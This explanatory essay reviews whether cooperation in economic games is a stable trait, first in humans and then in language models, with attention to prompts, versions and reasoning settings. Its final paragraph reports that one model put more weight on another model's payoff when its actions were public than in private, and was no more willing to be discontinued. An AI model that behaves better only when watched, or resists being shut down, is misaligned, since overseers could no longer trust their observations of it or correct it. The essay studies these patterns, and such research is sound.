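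The real test was whether the factor had anything to do with how people behave outside the games. Participants rated their own altruism, trust and trustworthiness, and so did friends, relatives and partners whom they had nominated. Two hundred participants also came back at least a week later to play again. These are the correlations between the general factor and the ratings:

| | First session: own rating | First session: others' ratings | Second session: own rating | Second session: others' ratings |
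|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Trust | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

In the first session, five of the six correlations were significant. Correlations were weaker for individual games. The amount people gave in the dictator game correlated at only 0.04 with their own ratings of their altruism and 0.03 with other people's ratings of it.

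In the second session, only one of the six correlations was significant, and their average fell from 0.21 to 0.12. McAuliffe and colleagues suggest that people share in their first game out of a habit of protecting their reputation, and then realize that nobody in the laboratory will know or care. People shared less as dictators and returned less in the trust game when they came back. But several of the drops in the table are small enough to be chance, and McAuliffe and colleagues propose their explanation as something for future studies to test.

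The games still measured something stable, since people's choices in the two sessions correlated at between 0.60 and 0.71. People can therefore roughly keep their rank in a set of games even when their choices become less closely related to what their friends see.

### Is 0.22 a small correlation?

In 2015 Haesevoets, Reinders Folmer and Van Hiel found an average correlation of 0.22 between people's choices in seven games, and they needed two factors to explain the pattern. They concluded that dispositions have little effect, because choices in one game explain less than 5% of the variation in choices in another (0.22² = 0.048).

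McAuliffe and colleagues reply that this calculation is wrong if a shared trait causes both choices. If two games load equally on the trait and correlate at 0.22, each loading is √0.22, or 0.47, and the trait accounts for 22% of the variation in each game. They add that personality psychologists want the items on a test of a broad trait to correlate at only 0.15 to 0.20, because items that correlate more strongly probably cover too narrow a range of behaviour.

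Both percentages are correct, but the 5% is relevant to predicting Anna's play in one game from her play in another, while the 22% is relevant to whether a general trait exists. The second use assumes that a trait produces the correlation. Other things could, such as a wish to appear consistent in front of the experimenter.

### Giving a lot and giving in return

Most of this research measures how much people give, not whether they cooperate conditionally. A player in a dictator game has nobody to respond to, and a single contribution to a public good depends partly on what the player expects from the others. So even if people who give a lot in one game also give a lot in another, that doesn't show that people who cooperate conditionally in one game also do so in the other.

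Horita, Takezawa and colleagues (2016) measured both how much people cooperated and how much this depended on others in *Transient nature of cooperation by pay-it-forward reciprocity*. In their experiment, 131 people in groups of 17 or 19 played in anonymous chains. Each could keep some money or pass it to the next person, who would receive double. In the pay-it-forward game, people first learned whether the person before them had given to them. In the reputation game, they learned whether the person they could give to had given to someone else. Everyone made up to 45 decisions in each game.

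People's overall rates of cooperation in the two games correlated at 0.50. Their rates of cooperation after seeing someone give correlated at 0.44, and their rates after seeing someone keep the money correlated at 0.42. The last two correlations don't by themselves show that people have a stable way of responding to others, because they could arise if people differed only in how often they give. If Carla gave 80% of the time and Ben 20% of the time, whatever they saw, all of their rates would carry over from game to game.

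When Horita and colleagues controlled for people's overall rates of cooperation, the two conditional correlations fell to 0.07 and 0.12, and neither was significant. They also scored directly how much each person's giving depended on what that person had seen, and this score correlated at only 0.10 between the games. In this experiment, people's overall level of cooperation carried over from one game to the other, but how conditional it was did not.

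The result is weaker evidence against conditional cooperation as a trait than it may seem. In the pay-it-forward game, people responded to the previous person's choice only in the first two rounds. Over the whole game, they gave 42% of the time whether or not they had received anything. If hardly anyone was responding, the differences between people's scores may be mostly noise, which wouldn't correlate with anything. In the reputation game, they gave 71% of the time to people who had given and 47% to people who had not, but giving in that game could benefit the giver, since others might reward a good reputation. With 131 people, a correlation of 0.10 is also compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.07 to 0.27.

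The two games also involve an unusual kind of conditionality, because nobody in these chains could return a favour to the person who had done it. Conditional cooperators in a public goods game respond to the people who share the pot with them. The Norwich players who matched other people's contributions in one public goods game, and did so again in other public goods games, faced much more similar situations.

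Unconditional cooperators are so rare that type labels mostly separate people who return cooperation from people who don't. That is close to separating high givers from low ones, so comparing the labels doesn't settle the matter.

### What twins gave

Twin studies are another way to look for lasting differences between people. Both kinds of twins usually grow up together, but identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of those that vary. If identical twins play more alike than fraternal twins do, genes probably contribute. Earlier studies estimated that genes account for 42% of the differences in responses to ultimatum offers, 31% in a dictator game, and between 10% and 32% in trust games.

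Hiraishi, Shikishima and colleagues (2015), in *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games*, used contribution tables, which let them estimate the genetic share separately for different levels of giving by others. Their first study, at a university in Tokyo, used the Zurich payoffs and included 98 pairs of identical twins and 29 pairs of fraternal twins. The second, run online about three years later with a higher return, included 64 identical and 22 fraternal pairs.

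| Others' average contribution | Genetic share, first study | Genetic share, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8% | 16% |
| Middle | 9–10% | 21% |
| High | 13% | 26% |

The genetic share seems to rise as the others give more. This would matter for the question of types, because free-riders and conditional cooperators both give little when the others do and differ only when the others are generous. But the estimates are too rough to establish the trend. The highest, 26%, has a plausible range of 2% to 52%.

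The method also can't return a genetic share of zero, because it assumes the share is positive. Its average estimate would therefore be above zero even if genes had no effect. In the first study, identical twins' unconditional contributions correlated at just 0.05, but the estimated genetic share was still 6%.

Seventy-three people took part in both studies. Their unconditional contributions correlated at 0.24 across the three years, and their contributions when others gave a lot correlated at 0.23. People have the same genes on both occasions, so if the same genes affected both choices, the genetic share could hardly exceed these correlations. The heritability estimates of 22% and 26% are therefore about as high as they could be. Hiraishi and colleagues take this as a sign that unreliable measurement keeps such estimates low. The correlations also show that a person's contribution table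 only weakly predicts the one they fill in years later, though the change of setting and payoffs must have lowered the correlations too.

### Predicting what people do outside the laboratory

In *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015) tested whether behaviour in economic games predicts other behaviour by bringing the same people to the laboratory on three days of one week. On the first day, participants said how often they had done 20 kinds of good deed, such as giving money to a stranger who needed it. On the second, they played seven games for real money, including dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games. On the third, they did an unrelated task and, as they left, encountered one of five situations the researchers had staged, in which they could give money or help someone.

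The seven games contained eight decisions, which makes 40 possible correlations with the five situations. According to LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab*, only one of the 40 was significant, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about two significant correlations. Behaviour in the games also didn't explain the good deeds people reported having done in the past.

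The published version, *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019), reached the same conclusion. Its review of earlier studies was slightly more encouraging, with an average correlation of 0.14 between behaviour in the games and behaviour in the field. That average may be too high, since researchers are more likely to publish a correlation than the lack of one.

### Averaging over many choices

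Whether someone helps a stranger while leaving a building depends on their mood, whether they are late and many other things. A choice in a single round of a game is also noisy, so Epstein's advice to add up many acts applies both to games and to helping outside the laboratory.

An experiment with 178 Belgian psychology students shows how much this helps. They played eight rounds each of a prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game and a commons dilemma, in which four players take what they like from a shared resource and the experimenters multiply what is left. The payoffs varied from round to round. The students also answered 12 sets of questions about behaviour outside the laboratory, such as giving blood, volunteering, donating money and saving energy. These are the average correlations:

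| | One round, one behaviour | Eight rounds, one behaviour | One round, all behaviours | Eight rounds, all behaviours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Public goods game | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Commons dilemma | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

Adding rounds helped most in the prisoner's dilemma because its rounds were the least correlated. The average correlation between two rounds was about 0.33, compared with about 0.75 in the public goods game. A single contribution therefore provides most of the information that eight contributions in the same sitting would, while a single choice between cooperating and defecting provides much less.

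Correcting the two correlations of 0.28 for the error that remains after averaging raises them only to about 0.35 for the prisoner's dilemma and 0.32 for the public goods game. Even perfectly measured games would therefore have left most of the differences in these behaviours unexplained. A questionnaire with six hypothetical choices about dividing money correlated more strongly with the combined behaviours than the games did, at 0.35, though the comparison somewhat favours the questionnaire because most of the behaviours were also self-reported.

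In *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) had people reconstruct their day, including any prosocial acts, for 14 days. The same people played three games on seven occasions. The games correlated weakly with single acts, but became much better predictors as the researchers combined more acts and more rounds. Spreading the games over seven occasions is an important improvement, because a person's mood that day can affect all eight rounds played in one sitting.

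These results are consistent with the failure of the 40 correlations. Watching someone play one game barely helps to predict whether they will help a particular stranger the next day, but watching people play many times can help to predict which of them will be more helpful over a fortnight.

### Climate action

Cutting emissions costs the person who does it money and benefits everyone else, so it is a social dilemma with a very large number of players. In *Cooperative phenotype predicts climate change belief and pro-environmental behaviour*, Claessens, Kelly and colleagues (2022) had 897 New Zealanders play a dictator game, a trust game, a public goods game and a stag hunt. All had already taken part in a national survey of attitudes. A general factor from the games correlated at 0.10 with whether people said they had made sacrifices to protect the environment, and at 0.16 with believing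 in and worrying about climate change.

Both correlations are very small, though statistically significant. The outcome in the first was a single question about past sacrifices, which can't be very reliable. But even if half of the variation in the answers was error, correcting for it would raise the correlation only to 0.14. Claessens and colleagues expected people who are unwilling to cooperate to find it convenient to doubt that there is a problem. The link with belief fits that idea, although people who give more in games may also differ in many other ways.

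Goeschl, Kettner and colleagues (2020), in *How much can we learn about voluntary climate action*, gave 135 people in Heidelberg €10 each and let them spend any part of it on cancelling European emission permits. The same people then made ten decisions, also for real money, in public goods games with different group sizes and returns.

On average, people gave similar shares in the games (34% of their tokens) and to the climate (27% of their €10), but individuals' choices in the games hardly predicted what they gave to the climate. The correlation between a person's average contribution in the games and their climate contribution was 0.13, which was not significant. At most a quarter of participants were in the same fifth of the sample in both tasks, and chance alone would have put a fifth of them there. Blanco and colleagues had found the same contrast between group and individual results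 when they used people's weights from one game to predict their choices in another. Averaging ten games didn't reveal a strong link, perhaps because there was only one decision about the climate.

The correlation was higher, especially among the students, in games that more closely resembled the climate problem, with large groups, low returns or unequal benefits. It was much lower among the 92 participants from the general public than among the students. This makes it harder to draw conclusions about the public from student experiments, even though students and others respond in the same direction to higher returns.

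Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, also found that a dictator game predicted behaviour in the field much better when it included elements of the field situation. *Lab Measures of Other-Regarding Preferences Can Predict Some Related on-the-Job Behaviour* (2015) found that costly cooperation in an experiment predicted, with some success, how the same people cooperated in comparable situations at work.

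A game that predicts a behavior better because it resembles that behavior is not necessarily a better measure of a general trait. It may measure what Doris calls stability within one narrow situation, such as responding to requests from charities, rather than consistency across different situations. The improvement in prediction from averaging is better evidence for a broad trait because it comes from combining different acts.

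### Which behaviour should a game predict?

Researchers also disagree about what would count as a fair test. They have compared social preference games with activities as different as fishing for shrimp, drinking beer and registering books in a library. If contributions to a public good predict some behaviour, it is easy to find an analogy between the two afterwards, and if they don't, a defender of the game can say that it was never meant to predict that behaviour.

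Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025), in *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, tried to establish in advance which settings outside the laboratory the games should apply to. They reviewed 52 papers from leading economics journals, used a language model to extend the review to other journals, and surveyed experimental economists. The three sources gave similar settings. Of the 52 papers, 34 named at least one setting, most often social and household life, followed by political and social issues.

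The settings named in papers on public goods games were somewhat different. Of the nine papers that used these games and named a setting, three mentioned how groups and teams work together, and only one mentioned environmental policy. By this standard, whether people do their share of a team's work is a more obvious test of the game than climate action.

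## Running the same test on language models

Researchers also run these games with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They describe the game in a prompt, the text a model receives, and record the choice in its reply. As with Anna, they can ask whether a model that cooperates in one game also cooperates in the other, but they first have to decide what counts as the same player.

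### What counts as an individual

Anna is the same person in both games, but a developer can replace a language model with a new version under nearly the same name, and a user can add a line to the prompt telling the model to be selfish. The "individual" could therefore be a model, a version of it, or a model with a particular prompt, and cooperation may be stable across the games for one of these but not for another.

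Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to cooperation in one run and defection in the next. Suppose a model cooperates in 60% of its runs in each game. A run of one game and a run of the other will then match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). This is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is zero, even though the model's cooperation rate is the same in both games. Comparing models' rates therefore makes more sense than comparing single runs.

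Researchers can easily run the same prompt many times, which removes much of the measurement error that affects the human studies. If a model cooperates in 95 of 100 runs, its true rate for that prompt is probably within about five points of 95%. But another wording might produce a different rate, and repeating the first prompt would not reveal this.

Models have probably also encountered the games in training, since their training text includes explanations of why a selfish player defects. A model that defects in both games may just be repeating the textbook answer. Replacing "cooperate" and "defect" with neutral letters doesn't disguise the payoffs. The model also can't exchange its points for anything, whereas most of the human players earned money.

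Each kind of study can test a different sense of stability:

| What researchers do | What they can test |
|---|---|
| Have one model play both games | Whether its label is the same in both |
| Have many models play both games | Whether the models keep their rank order |
| Change the payoffs for one model | Whether a fixed weight on the other player's payoff explains its choices |
| Have one model play many rounds | Whether its rule stays the same over time |

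Comparing two versions is more like comparing Anna with a relative than like retesting Anna.

### One-shot games

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested models from 2024 and early 2025 in both games and in a dictator game. It compared four standard models with four reasoning counterparts, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Each model played each game 100 times. In the public goods game, four players each gave or kept their whole endowment, and the total given was doubled.

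| Model | Dictator game: share given | Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | Public goods game: contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 100 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 32% | 96 | 93 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30% | 3 | 2 |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95 | 96 |
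| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16 | 20 |

Across the eight rows, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and contributions to the public good correlate at 0.99. For people, the correlation was 0.13 in Norway and about 0.4 among the Americans who played both games in one sitting. Averaging over 100 runs explains only part of the difference, because single runs drawn from these models would still correlate at about 0.79.

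The 0.99 comes almost entirely from the gap between four models that cooperated more than 90% of the time in both games and four that cooperated less than 25% of the time. If the labels in the two games were unrelated, the chance of the same four models being in the cooperative group both times would be 1 in 70. But the eight models are four pairs of close relatives, so even the 1-in-70 figure overstates the evidence.

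Generosity in the dictator game predicted cooperation less well, correlating at 0.35 with cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.46 with contributions to the public good. DeepSeek-V3 gave away nearly half its money as a dictator, yet defected in 97 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. This pattern would not come from a general willingness to give, but it might come from recognising the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game as versions of the same textbook problem.

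In all four pairs, the reasoning model was less cooperative in all three games, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o break its decision in the public goods game into steps. Its rate of contributing fell from 96% with no steps to 33% with fifteen, so a change of prompt can turn a model that nearly always cooperates into one that usually defects. Extra reasoning may not be the only cause, since one step in Li and Shirado's example was to "ensure self-interest".

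More recent models gave a more uniform result. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including some from the Gemini 3 family, on a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game and two other dilemmas. All six defected throughout, whether or not they were reasoning models. The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game were well matched, because in both games a player who defected on cooperators gained half of what the others lost.

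All six models therefore kept the same label, but the experiment can't show whether cooperative models stay cooperative, because it included none. With every model in one category, chance agreement is 100% and kappa is undefined. Tewolde and colleagues also describe the models as "instructed with selfish goals". If the prompts for the one-shot games included such an instruction, the models may have defected because they were following it.

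### Twenty-five models in repeated games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It covers 25 models, from GPT-4o Mini to early 2026 releases such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The models played 38 games, most for ten rounds, with the full history of earlier rounds in the prompt. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

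These rates are averages over ten cooperation games, according to the supplementary table, although one of the paper's figures labels them as prisoner's dilemma rates. Four of the games are prisoner's dilemmas and three are public goods games. The paper doesn't give rates for each game or a correlation between the two kinds, so its tables can't show whether cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma predicts contributions to a public good. Affonso has published the underlying data, so other researchers could calculate the correlation.

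The averages also depend on whom the models played. Sixteen mostly smaller models played each other, copies of themselves and fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. Nine larger models played only the fixed strategies. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% of the time after a defection. The figures for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 were 68.5% and 5.1%. Opus's opponents cooperated in 72% of the rounds used for these figures, and Haiku's in 50%. If Haiku's opponents had cooperated as often as Opus's, and Haiku had responded in the same way, the gap between the two models' cooperation rates in these rounds would have shrunk from about 32 points to about 17. But the models partly caused the difference in their opponents' cooperation, because tit-for-tat cooperates more with a player who cooperates more.

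A label measured on one version of a model is a poor guide to the next, because cooperation rates changed a great deal between versions. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 50.3% of the time and GPT-5 Mini 6.3%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated 8.3% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 56.8%. Neither trend holds for all of the developer's models. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time, and the rate fell from 56.2% for Gemini 3 Pro to 35.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

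Affonso also compared cooperation with behaviour in other kinds of games. When bargaining over a sum of money, models demanded a narrow range of shares, from 32% to 51%, and Affonso concludes that bargaining is unrelated to cooperation. The paper reports no correlation for this either, and some of its figures suggest that the two are related. The Claude models, four of which had high cooperation rates, demanded 32% to 41%, while the newest GPT models, some of which rarely cooperated, demanded more.

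The averages for the seven developers don't establish whether trust, measured by how much a model sends in trust games, rises with cooperation. The correlation between the two is 0.79 without Llama 3.3 70B but only 0.09 with it. Llama cooperated just 19.9% of the time, yet its trust score of 0.59 was higher than the average for any other developer.

### Conditional cooperation or a bet on the future

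Most of the 25 models cooperated more after cooperation than after defection, as conditional cooperators do. In a repeated game, however, a selfish player may do the same to keep the cooperation going. The prompts gave the number of rounds, so that motive was absent in the last one. Between the ninth and tenth rounds, cooperation fell from 54.1% to zero for Gemini 3 Pro and from 47.1% to 1.5% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the last round. Models that look like the same type for nine rounds may therefore turn out to be different types in a one-shot game.

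People also cooperate less when they will not play the same partner again. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that human cooperation was 56.1% with fixed partners and 28.5% with changing partners. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions. When partners changed, Gemma's rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%. Always cooperating makes Qwen a very stable type, but it also means that changing partners, which strongly affects human cooperation, has no effect on Qwen's.

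Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven agents play 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, each agent chose between a group without sanctions and one whose members could reward and punish each other. The models were from 2024 and early 2025. Giving 5 or fewer of 20 tokens counted as free-riding. The four standard models never free-rode, while the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview did so 69% and 51% of the time.

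The pattern was less clear for o3-mini, another reasoning model, which the researchers tested at three levels of reasoning effort. It free-rode 7% of the time at the low setting, never at the medium setting and 30% of the time at the high setting. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens as effort increased. So more reasoning doesn't always mean smaller contributions, and the same model can free-ride at quite different rates depending on a setting the user chooses.

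Some models behaved very differently from one study to another. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 of 20 tokens here, more than any other model, but had one of the lower cooperation rates in Affonso's experiment. DeepSeek-V3 contributed 14.3 tokens here but contributed in only 23% of Li and Shirado's one-shot games. Sanctions, repetition and the prompts may explain some of these differences. In Affonso's games, Llama cooperated more often after a defection (22.2%) than after cooperation (14.3%). This is the mismatcher pattern, which in people is often a sign of guessing.

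### Giving a model the contribution table

None of these studies repeated Eichenseer and Moser's design by giving the same model both a contribution table and a sequential prisoner's dilemma. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) comes closest. It gave Qwen 2.5 models, released in 2024, a contribution table with 11 rows instead of 21 and asked about each row 20 times.

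The largest model, with 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), gave between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens more for each extra token the others gave. This slope varied with the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The slope was 0.25 to 0.34 for a model with 7 billion parameters and 0.12 to 0.23 for one with 1.5 billion. Only the largest model's slopes fall between the 0.39 of the Americans who free-rode in the prisoner's dilemma and the 0.83 of those who conditionally cooperated.

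A slope averaged over separate runs doesn't identify a type the way Anna's table does. A slope of 0.5 could come from a weak conditional cooperator, which gives half as much as the others in every run. It could also come from a model that acts as a strong conditional cooperator in half of the runs, matching what the others give, and as a free-rider in the rest, giving nothing.

Some models may not be responding to the game at all. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested 41 open-weight models, including Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, in six games. In one game, several small models took 9.5 to 10 of the 10 tokens available to them from a shared resource, as a free-rider would. In another, small models gave 8.7 to 9.8 of their 10 tokens per round to avert a collective loss, although one or two from each player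 would have been enough. The simplest explanation is that these models tend to choose large numbers. An experimenter who used only one of the two games could have mistaken this habit for selfishness or generosity.

### Wording, language and the size of the payoffs

Kumar and colleagues also reworded their prompts, which made an average difference of 0.007 on a scale from 0 (the best outcome for the group) to 1 (the selfish one). That average combines all the models, so shifts in opposite directions could have canceled out. Teo found such shifts when describing the public goods game as cooperative or competitive. The description had no overall effect, but competitive wording lowered the first contributions of larger models and raised those of smaller ones.

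Multiplying every payoff by the same number is a good test of a fixed preference weight. If all the payoffs are ten times larger, the gain from defecting and the other player's loss both rise tenfold, so the weight needed to cooperate stays the same. Yet *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), which reports 12,000 pairings in five languages, found that payoff size affected cooperation and that the effect varied by model and language.

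*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) tested three 2024 models in English and Vietnamese. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o defected more when the payoffs were smaller, Mistral Large defected more when they were larger, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no consistent pattern. Huynh and colleagues suspect that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes tried to maximize penalties that it should have minimized, so misunderstanding may account for some of these results.

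The effect of language carried over between games for GPT-4o but not for Mistral Large. In the prisoner's dilemma, both models tended to defect in Vietnamese when the prompt told players to be cooperative. In a three-player public goods game, GPT-4o again cooperated less in Vietnamese, but Mistral Large cooperated equally often in both languages. Huynh and colleagues ran each version of the public goods game at most ten times, so small differences could easily be due to chance.

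When the prompt told players to be selfish, all three models contributed in at most about 2% of cases. For many purposes, then, it is more useful to treat the prompt, rather than the model, as the individual being tested. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) takes this approach by giving models a weight for how much to value another player's payoff, then having them play a centipede game, in which players take turns deciding whether to continue. Researchers could give a model the same weight in a prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game to see whether it predicts the model's choices in both.

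### Teamwork and newer models

Kumar and colleagues also tested whether play in the games predicts how well models work together. Teams of agents shared a budget while they analysed data and wrote a scientific report. Models that had contributed more to their group in the public goods game wrote less accurate and less complete reports, though the reports scored higher on a measure of quality. If the games measured a general willingness to work for the group, we would expect these models' reports to score higher on all three measures.

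Even these mixed effects may be less certain than they seem. The analysis uses 3,473 combinations of models and conditions, but each model has the same game scores in all of its combinations. The analysis therefore has only 41 models from which to estimate the effects of six game scores and five other characteristics. The published equation has no term for other differences between models, so its margins of error are probably too narrow.

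*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) tested the newest models in these studies, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Fable 5.1, using choices that affect another model instead of a standard dilemma. When its actions were public, GPT-5.6 Sol put more weight on credits for the other model and gave up preferred tasks more readily, but it was no more willing to let itself be discontinued. The paper attributes GPT-5.6 Sol's cooperation to a mixture of concern for the other model and self-interest. Because the weight it put on the other model's credits depended on whether its actions were public, a single fixed weight can't describe its behavior, and an estimate from private choices would understate how cooperative it is in public.
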